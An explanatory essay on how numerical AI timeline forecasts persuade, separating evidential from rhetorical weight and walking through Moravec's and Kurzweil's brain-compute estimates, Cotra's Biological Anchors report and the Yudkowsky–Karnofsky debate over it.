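# Numerical forecasts as persuasion in arguments about AI risk

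## What a numerical forecast can add to an argument about AI risk

A numerical forecast about artificial intelligence is an estimate, usually a date or a probability, based on measured trends and stated assumptions. Some forecasters compare the computing power of the human brain with the growth of computer hardware. Others extrapolate from trends in test results, or multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. People who think AI could do great harm often cite these figures, and so do people who think any such harm is a long way off.

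Forecasters give dates for different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The choice of event can matter more than the choice of method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

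### Possible, near and dangerous

Anyone who argues that AI is an urgent threat is making at least three claims: that advanced AI is possible, that it is near, and that it is dangerous. Writers often slide from one to the next. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, moves from the first to the second in a few lines. It argues that because no barrier in principle rules out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. A critic answered that superintelligence might arrive in any of a great many decades, so any particular one deserves a very small probability. The critic can accept that superintelligence is possible and still deny that it is near. The absence of a barrier is compatible with arrival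 anywhere from five to five hundred years from now, and a timeline model is an attempt to narrow that range.

The claim that AI is dangerous is also separate from the claim that it is near. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that smarter-than-human AI is lethal without predicting when it will arrive. It draws a comparison with the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first test was six years away. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first large harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else, whether or not AGI is close.

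A timeline model estimates when advanced AI will arrive. It assumes that such AI is possible, and none of its inputs describes what the AI would do. An early date makes the danger more urgent for people who already accept it, because they have less time to prepare. It makes the danger more likely only if some further premise holds, for instance that developers in a hurry take less care. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that researchers had put considerable effort into estimating timelines but much less into asking how the date changes the risk.

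### What a median leaves out

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. Forecasters usually summarize it by its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the 2020 Biological Anchors report, which used the brain's computing power to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, had a median of 2052 but also gave a 15% probability of arrival by 2036.

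Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives a more lopsided example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's published distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, four years off at the time of writing, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Forethought argues that almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand something like three to five. If so, a hearer can come away with more confidence about the date than Kokotajlo expressed.

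### The calculation most of the models share

Many of the models base their arrival dates for advanced AI on the compute it would need. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these quantities, estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or a doubling every 5.2 months.

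Besides adding hardware, developers can improve their algorithms, data and training techniques, which lets them reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI tracks this gain in *AI software progress*. Effective compute is compute multiplied by that gain. If developers use four times as much compute as a year ago, and each operation achieves 2.5 times as much, effective compute has grown tenfold.

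Now suppose that the largest training run today uses P, that advanced AI requires R, and that the available amount multiplies by g each year. After t years it stands at P × g^t. Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives

years to arrival = log(R / P) / log(g)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 10^26, R is 10^32 and g is 10. The gap is a factor of 10^6, which compute growing tenfold a year would close in six years. Published models are more elaborate. They may replace R with a probability distribution, and g with a curve, since spending cannot keep multiplying forever. Extrapolations of time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can finish, use task length instead of compute and often keep the same form.

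The arithmetic is indisputable, but all the information about AI comes from the inputs. How much each input affects the result depends on the others, as a few more invented cases show.

| Gap between required and present compute | Growth of 1.41× a year (doubling every two years) | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 27 years | 5.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^6 | 40 years | 8.6 years | 5.1 years |
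| 10^9 | 60 years | 12.9 years | 7.7 years |

Sarma and colleagues warn that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude and that modest changes in such inputs can move a forecast by decades. The table shows that these errors matter most when compute grows slowly. If compute doubles every two years, an error of three orders of magnitude in the compute requirement, which nobody can measure, moves the date by twenty years. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same error moves it by a little over four.

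The growth rate is also uncertain. The right-hand column assumes that each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a much higher rate for algorithms, though one commenter thought 60× was too high and 3× too low. Replacing 3 with 60 cuts the time to close a gap of 10^6 from 5.1 years to 2.4. But "catch-up" progress is the decline in compute needed to match what earlier models could do, and the frontier may not advance at the same rate.

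### Evidential weight

A model's evidential weight is how far the date it predicts should move a reader's opinion. The likelihood ratio measures this weight. It is the probability of seeing the model's result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the odds form of the theorem, in which the reader multiplies the old odds of the hypothesis by this ratio to get the new ones.

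A reader might think that advanced AI is either 10 or 30 years away, with equal probability, and then see a long report that gives the answer "about 30 years". If a report of this kind would give that answer with probability 0.8 when the truth is 30 years, and with probability 0.6 when the truth is 10, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.33 to 1, so the reader's probability for 30 years should rise from 50% to 57%, however long the report is. If the second figure were 0.1, the ratio would be 8 and the probability should rise to 89%.

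Habit is one possible reason that a competent report would so often give 30 years when the truth is 10. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in past predictions, in which forecasters have tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, although this finding rests on a limited dataset. Another possible reason is that models have free parameters, which are numbers that the data do not fix and the modeller must choose. A modeller who finds an answer of 10 years absurd can, in good faith, go back and choose different ones.

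The conclusion a reader should draw from a forecast also depends on what they believed beforehand, so two people can give the same timeline model the weight it deserves and still disagree about the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) gives the example of an HIV test that comes back positive for 99% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones, a likelihood ratio of nearly 20. A positive result means a 69% probability of infection for a patient from a group where one in ten has the virus, but only 2% where the rate is one in a thousand.

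A laboratory knows its error rates because it has tested many patients whose condition it could confirm. Nobody has comparable data for timeline models, so any likelihood ratio for a real model is a judgement, and the 0.8 and 0.6 above are made up. Such a judgement can still be useful. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that rough upper and lower bounds on the ratio can be enough when exact values are unavailable. It may be possible, for example, to argue that a model's ratio lies between 1 and 3 without being able to justify a more exact figure.

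### Rhetorical weight

If the reader of the 30-year report comes away 75% confident, their odds are 3 to 1. Those odds would be right for evidence with a ratio of 3, but this evidence had a ratio of 1.33, so the reader's confidence is 18 percentage points too high. Where that surplus comes from the model's form (its length, equations, graphs or decimal places), it is the model's rhetorical weight, meaning belief change beyond what the evidence justifies. Quantitative scaffolding, the equations, graphs and estimates that someone builds around a speculative claim, can carry evidential weight, rhetorical weight or both. The surplus does not always favour alarm, and in this example it makes the reader too confident that there is time.

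Advocates openly discuss using forecasts to persuade. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, conceded that a good estimate can serve "as a tool for outreach" but thought that most timeline updates changed no decisions. A commenter replied that empirically grounded forecasts had already drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have focused on other things. The PauseAI US leader answered that timelines create panic and invite quibbles over the forecast. Both were discussing how forecasts affect an audience, which is a fair subject but separate from whether the forecasts are right.

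People sometimes over-react to weak evidence even when nothing else encourages them to. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, each equally likely, and told them what was in both. The participants saw one card and stated the probability of each deck. When the card justified less than 60% confidence, they shifted their estimates too far, and they treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. When it justified more than about two thirds, they shifted too little, with the switch from over-reaction to under-reaction at 64%.

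The 57% report falls in the range where people over-react, but the effect is small. The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data turns a correct answer of 57% into an average answer of about 58.5%, an error of 1.5 points, far below the imagined reader's 18. The participants also knew exactly how informative each card was, which no reader of a timeline model does. So the experiment gives some reason to expect people to over-react to weak evidence even when it comes without equations. To isolate the effect of form, a researcher would have to give people the same result with and without the equations.

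### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the two kinds of weight in a real model.

A forecast is evidence for a hypothesis only if the forecast would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. If a modeller would have published much the same date whatever the trends had looked like, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the date provides almost no evidence, even if it is correct. Readers can judge this better if they know whether the modeller fixed the free parameters before seeing the result, and whether other people who used the method got different dates.

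A sensitivity analysis shows which input most affects a forecast by changing the inputs one at a time and watching the output. Sometimes a single free parameter moves the forecast date by decades, while the carefully measured inputs barely change it. The forecast is then about as reliable as the reasons for choosing that parameter's value. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one, partly for this reason.

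As Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against the arrival of AGI, but models also imply growth rates, costs and intermediate achievements that people can check sooner. Superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts. Someone who had said 50% would have assigned that result more than twenty times the probability they did, and so gained credibility relative to them by the same factor. A match between forecast and outcome can be hard to interpret, though, because forecasts attract money and talent to what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

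Judging whether readers changed their minds by as much as the result justified requires knowing their confidence before and after, along with a defensible likelihood ratio. Readers can move too little as well as too much, and the card players gave strong evidence too little credit. How far a reader moves is a poor guide to whether the change was justified. A reader with firm and well-founded views on the brain's computation may be right to ignore a model that assumes something else. Another reader may first learn about the growth of compute from the same model and be right to move a long way.

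## 1988 to 2020: dating advanced AI from the brain's computing power

### Moravec: from the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec published the best-known early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). Nobody knew how to measure the brain's computing power, so Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its circuits unusually well, and engineers had written robot vision programs that did some of the same work, detecting edges and movement. Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* puts the retina's work at about a billion computations a second, the full power of a Cray 2 supercomputer.

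Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by counting neurons, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. He arrived at 10 trillion (10^13) operations a second, equivalent to ten thousand retinas. *Mind Children* predicted that if the price of computing kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Those two dates imply a ten-thousandfold fall in price over twenty years, or a halving every 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only five years, so a rough estimate seemed good enough for the forecast.

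In his book, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with the brain's computing power, and he seems to have expected machines to overtake people in every important way within about fifty years. People often misquote 2010 as his date for human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary conversations that attacks the whole approach, has a fictional Moravec promise "strong AI" for about that year.

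The hardware half of the forecast came true. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year when supercomputers reached the required speed, though without a source. But nobody built a human-level AI in 2010. The hardware success is good evidence for extrapolating hardware trends over two decades, but it hardly bears on whether 10^13 operations a second are enough for a mind (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because supercomputers would have reached that speed in the same year whether the brain performs 10^13 operations a second or 10^17.

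Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, later raised the estimate tenfold, to 10^14 instructions a second. He kept his figure for the retina, the best-understood number in the calculation, at a billion instructions a second, but multiplied it by 100,000 after switching from counting neurons to comparing volumes. Even the higher estimate assumes very efficient programs that copy what groups of neurons achieve. It allows only about 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron.

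Moravec also explained why a fast enough supercomputer would not by itself produce AI. He argued that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less, so AI research had to wait until the computing power became affordable. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about the same time, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

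### Kurzweil's graphs

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the method to a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His best-known graph shows how many calculations a second $1,000 could buy in each year of the twentieth century, and continues the curve through the twenty-first. Levels on the graph mark the computing power of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains combined. Readers can find the date of brain-equivalent hardware where the curve crosses the human level. Kurzweil put that date around 2020, and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

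The past part of the curve records real machines, but the level for the human brain is an estimate. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's original figure. The graph's vertical scale covers dozens of orders of magnitude, so a thousandfold difference appears as a small gap between two lines. The graph therefore makes a guess about biology look much like a century of price data.

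### The 2020 report: from running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain's speed with the computer's. By 2020 the leading AI systems were neural networks, which developers train by running them on a huge number of examples and adjusting their parameters, the numbers that store what they have learned, after each batch. Training takes far more computation than running the finished network for a second. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called the Biological Anchors report, therefore estimated the total compute needed to train a transformative model and then asked when somebody could pay for it. By "transformative" Cotra meant a model that would raise the world economy's growth rate from 3% a year to roughly 30%.

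Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She released the report as a draft in four online documents, with spreadsheets and code that let readers substitute their own numbers. The report is more than 200 pages long with its appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. On the opening page of the third part, Cotra described the report as a work in progress that did not represent the foundation's institutional view. She also asked readers not to circulate it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting the key graphs on social media.

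Most of the report's weight rests on one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses in each subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, and H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds each example lasts.

To estimate F, Cotra started with the brain, drawing on a survey of the neuroscience by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. In that survey, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP a second. She then multiplied by ten because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than evolved brains. She based this partly on a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who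 found that human technologies tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

Cotra estimated P, the number of parameters, from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. These networks perform about 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. She assumed that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, because people speak two or three words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. This gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, which she centred on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 1.75 × 10^11 parameters.

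Cotra estimated the number of training examples by extrapolating from experiments with much smaller networks, which gave about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, that comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or about two per parameter.

### Horizon length

Cotra called horizon length (H) her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how long a model has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Because the formula multiplies everything else by H, raising H from a second to a year increases the estimated computation needed for training more than ten-million-fold.

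The case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She thought researchers were unlikely to write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to train the ability to learn, as evolution did. Natural selection acted on our ancestors once a generation, so a "naive" guess for the horizon length H is months or years.

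She also listed ways around this. A human supervisor can reward a sensible step immediately, as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can imitate experts, or learn short pieces of reasoning and combine them. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. For example, OpenAI's program for the game Dota played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty.

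One calculation in the report shows how little the available evidence constrained the answer. It assumes that a fraction q of the training examples concerns the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder concerns tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody had measured q or knew whether training would follow this pattern.

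Cotra dealt with the problem by splitting the range into three parts, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. Multiplying the central values for the middle part gives 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead and got a lower median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

### The six anchors

Cotra's report assigns separate probabilities to six hypotheses about the compute required. Three use the different horizon ranges and start from the brain's computing power, while the other three start from other biological quantities. Hadshar counts four anchors in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* because the first three hypotheses share a starting point.

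| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with ten times the brain's computation; each example lasts 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same computation per second, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes; examples last 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
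| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the closest to Moravec's approach. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in total, only around ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra thought this was far too low, because existing networks already needed many lifetimes of experience and achieved much less with it. She "somewhat arbitrarily" raised the median by three orders of magnitude to 10^27, and a later adjustment raised it to 10^28.

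For evolution, Cotra estimated that the first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or 10^16 seconds, and that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm. If 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time, each doing 10^4 FLOP a second, the total is 10^41 FLOP. Cotra said she believed engineers could improve on natural selection in several easy ways, but she did not lower the figure. She might have undercounted evolution's computation elsewhere, which made leaving the figure unchanged an "easy fudge". Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long horizon anchor, which seemed odd for a hypothesis meant to be more pessimistic. The figure she used therefore depended on how the anchors looked as a set, as well as on biology.

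She then reasoned that if a transformative model needed no more compute than AlphaStar, some company would already have trained one. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, about 10% of the short horizon's and very little of the others. The inference is reasonable, though it relies on companies noticing and taking such an opportunity, and the adjustment can only make the forecast later.

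Some evidence did bear on the weights. Cotra estimated that if the genome anchor were right, training a network to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would have cost only two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried to build such systems without reaching that level, which was evidence against the genome anchor, so she gave it less weight. Their lack of success was unsurprising under her main method, which put the cost at about $200 million. The framework also implied that the AI of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than a bee and substantially less capable than a mouse. Cotra found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what existed, but this was a weaker check, because it is hard to say what a language model would have had to do to fail it.

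Cotra still set most of the weights by judgement, and said they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. She put 90% on the evolution amount of compute or less being enough, and 80% on the long horizon amount or less. She gave 65% to the four hypotheses that needed less compute than these, which left 15% of the 80% for long horizon and a further 10% for evolution to reach 90%. She could see how someone might replace the 80% with about a third. Scaling down the five weights that make up the 80% in proportion would cut the model's probability for 2050 from 46% to roughly 20%.

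### When somebody could pay

The other half of the model estimates how much compute the richest developer could buy in each year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the anchors and relatively little on this part. Cotra is candid in the relevant passages of the report, which Hadshar quotes.

Cotra's report forecast that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that the price of compute would then halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10^24. From 2008 to 2018, the price had halved more slowly, about every 3.5 years. Cotra expected some return to the older, faster pace, partly because a powerful new chip had just come out. She called these forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own technical forecasts. She trusted them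 only until about 2040.

She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, then estimated the cost in 2040. The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion, so one of them could put hundreds of billions into a project to build transformative AI. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take much of that money, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run. Spending would therefore have to double roughly every two years between 2025 and 2040. It would eventually reach a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's annual output. The United States spent more than that on the Manhattan Project, at about 1.7% of a year's output over five years, and on the Apollo programme, at about 3.6% over its four peak years.

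Cotra's best data on algorithmic progress, from image recognition, showed the compute requirement halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that does not yet exist. Her spreadsheet also caps the total gain by 2100, at levels ranging from a hundredfold for the lifetime and short horizon anchors to a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor. She had thought less about algorithmic progress than about the model's other three main components. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) discusses it again when it examines why the forecast dates proved too late.

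Nearly every input combines a measurement with a judgement, in very different proportions.

| Input | Measured or on record | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's computation | Synapse numbers and firing rates | How many FLOP one signal at a synapse is worth |
| Size of the model | Operations per parameter in existing networks | Ten times the brain's computation |
| Number of examples | How data needs grow in small networks | That the pattern holds for networks over a thousand times larger |
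| Horizon length | Horizons of a few existing systems | The whole range from one second to 32 years |
| Weights on the anchors | Which kinds of learning had failed so far | The percentages |
| Hardware prices | Past prices | Halving every 2.5 years, and the ceiling |
| Spending | Company finances, costs of past megaprojects | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years, the 1% ceiling |
| Algorithms | Progress on narrow tasks | Halving every 2 to 3.5 years, and the ceilings |

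### From FLOP to a year

The medium horizon anchor, which has the most weight, shows how the assumptions lead to a date. The figures below use the report's assumptions about hardware and spending. They also assume that the computation needed halves every three years as algorithms improve, and that US output was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
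|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^33 |
| 2045 | $440 billion (ceiling) | 1 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 2049 | $495 billion (ceiling) | 3 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^32 | 1.2 × 10^32 |

In 2025 the computing requirement is 75 million times larger than the biggest affordable run. Growing budgets, cheaper hardware and better algorithms narrow the gap until it closes between 2048 and 2049. Progress slows in the early 2040s, when spending reaches a ceiling that rises only as fast as the economy.

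The same arithmetic gives about 2037 for the short horizon anchor and about 2064 for the long one. The three anchors use the same network, training algorithms and hardware, and differ only in horizon length. Horizon length therefore accounts for the 27-year difference, although almost no measurements support the values used for it.

For each year, Cotra's full model takes the share of each anchor's distribution that lies within the affordable amount of computing power, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results. In the year when the medium horizon median becomes affordable, for example, that anchor contributes half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points. Hadshar reports that Cotra's best guesses gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the same curve as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80%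 by 2100.

Other summaries give slightly different dates. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky rounds to a 50% chance by about 2055. Hadshar gives Cotra's own overall median as 2050, which Cotra moved to 2040 in 2022. The differences between 2050, 2052 and 2055 matter very little because the model's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

The affordability inputs mattered as much as the anchors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which about thirty superforecasters answered questions close to Cotra's on hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left the anchors and weights unchanged. The model's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and its probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The biggest cause was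 spending, which the superforecasters' answers implied would double every 8.4 years. In a separate survey, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was under 4%, so they would not have endorsed even the later date.

### What the report said about its own limits

Cotra's dates are for when a developer could afford the training run, but transformative AI could arrive earlier or later. As Karnofsky explains, the model assumes that transformative AI will probably follow once a developer can pay for the compute, although a developer also needs researchers, preliminary experiments and some way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at the task that matters. Finding suitable tasks and data might take longer than raising the money. Transformative AI might also come sooner, if someone finds a far cheaper method that resembles none of the anchors or if many specialised systems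 together do what Cotra expects of one giant network.

The report expected its dates to be too early for the next few years, too late for periods more than fifty years away, and most useful in between. A model that learns by acting needs a simulated world to act in, and Cotra added no computing power for running one, as a post titled *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* notes. The omission hardly matters for a network trained on stored text, but it could be very large for an attempt to repeat evolution, which makes 10^41 a doubtful upper limit. For the 10% of cases in which even that amount was too little, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

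Popular accounts of Cotra's report often dropped the distinction between when transformative AI would become affordable to train and when it would arrive. Astral Codex Ten introduces the report as a study of "when human-level AI would arrive". AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, presents it as a model of when powerful AI "might appear". Karnofsky tells readers they can roughly read the main graph as the probability that transformative AI exists by a given year, but adds that the report is more nuanced.

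## 2021 and 2022: was the Biological Anchors report evidence?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and had been writing about advanced AI since the 1990s, attacked the Biological Anchors report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that readers could learn almost nothing about the date from the calculation, whatever values it used, and that they should throw it away. He did not offer better values for Cotra's inputs. Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Much of the argument took place in the comments under these two pieces, where readers tested some of the claims against data.

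### The quantity nobody knows

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of AGI depends on how much compute developers can afford, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute an AGI would need at each level of knowledge. People can measure and extrapolate the first. The second grows over time but has no obvious unit. In the simple formula, AGI arrives once the available compute P reaches the requirement R. Yudkowsky argues that R falls as knowledge grows, along a curve that nobody has seen. Someone who can draw only the rising line for P can say that the two will probably cross, but not when.

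He illustrates this with a joke law: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Suppose the law is exactly true, destroying the world takes an IQ of 200 today, and the smartest people have an IQ of 190. Then someone will be able to destroy it in 15 years. The arithmetic is right, but the 200 is invented, and inventing it in five different ways would not make the forecast more reliable.

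Cotra thought an estimate based on the brain was better than an invented number. Yudkowsky replied that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see why that comparison fails because they know something about how bodies and chips use energy. He argued that if they knew as much about how brains and future AIs use computation, they would find the comparison of FLOP just as useless.

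Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines had begun to match insects at roughly the power insects use, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought computation came close to meeting these conditions. The steady gains from larger training runs are good evidence that compute matters, but much weaker evidence that the threshold lies near the brain's figure. The report had little more than loose comparisons, like the one with bees, to support that second claim.

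Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave more weight to Christiano's comparison of natural and human designs because it made the gap between brains and computers look finite and ordinary. He also noticed that Christiano's estimates of that gap span five orders of magnitude. At the rate Cotra's model projects for the 2040s, covering five orders of magnitude would take at least twenty years.

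### Can a halving time stand for new ideas?

Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, by assuming that the compute required falls steadily. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. If the requirement halves every two to three years, the methods of 2021 were only about fifty times as efficient as those of 2006, so a researcher with 2006 techniques and fifty times the compute could have matched anything deep learning had done since. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats this as absurd. In 2006 researchers could barely get networks of more than a few layers to learn, and extra compute would have helped them little. Yudkowsky expected the makers of AGI to abandon Cotra's approach altogether for one that used compute differently.

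In the most popular comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman disagreed. He argued that compute probably explained more of the progress, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human effort going into AI by only a few. Compute also helped produce the new ideas, he said, since people with more of it can run more experiments. Another reader, Mark Xu, suggested that the two views could be reconciled if each method has a range in which more compute improves it, after which the gains fade, and new methods mostly extend that range.

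Alexander reprints Christiano's comparison of the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. For reaching the 2015 standard of play, software mattered more than hardware, because nobody could scale the old program up that far. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the target, and it is highest for targets that older methods could not reach at all, which may well include transformative AI. Shulman may be right about what usually drives progress, but a fixed halving time still describes it poorly.

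Yudkowsky also argued that the report's dates were too late. He pictured a scale with the computation of all evolution at one end and that of a single brain's lifetime at the other. A civilisation that knows nothing about minds has to search blindly, as evolution did, but as it learns more it can move towards the lifetime end. Because knowledge is rarely lost, the computation required should keep falling. His imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that he cannot call the estimate worthless and also say which way it errs. Yudkowsky grants that the objection is partly fair, but separates the two claims. He thinks the biological method tells us very little, and he expects an earlier date because of his own view of AI, which has nothing to do with biology. He repeated this in 2025 in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he summed up his reply to Cotra as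 "You don't know, I don't know" and said that his answer, if somebody insisted on a direction, was "too long".

The second claim is harder to assess than the first because Yudkowsky declined to name a median, admitting only that his behaviour implied one "well before 2050". Alexander pointed out that Moravec, the main cautionary example, had expected AI too soon. The history of failed forecasts therefore did not support the view that Cotra's date was too late.

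### An upper limit on the wait

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had mistaken the report's purpose. The report considers what happens if AI arrives by a path other than brute force. Cotra reasons that by the time a developer can afford the brute-force route, somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. The cost of brute force therefore sets a soft upper limit on how long AI will take to arrive.

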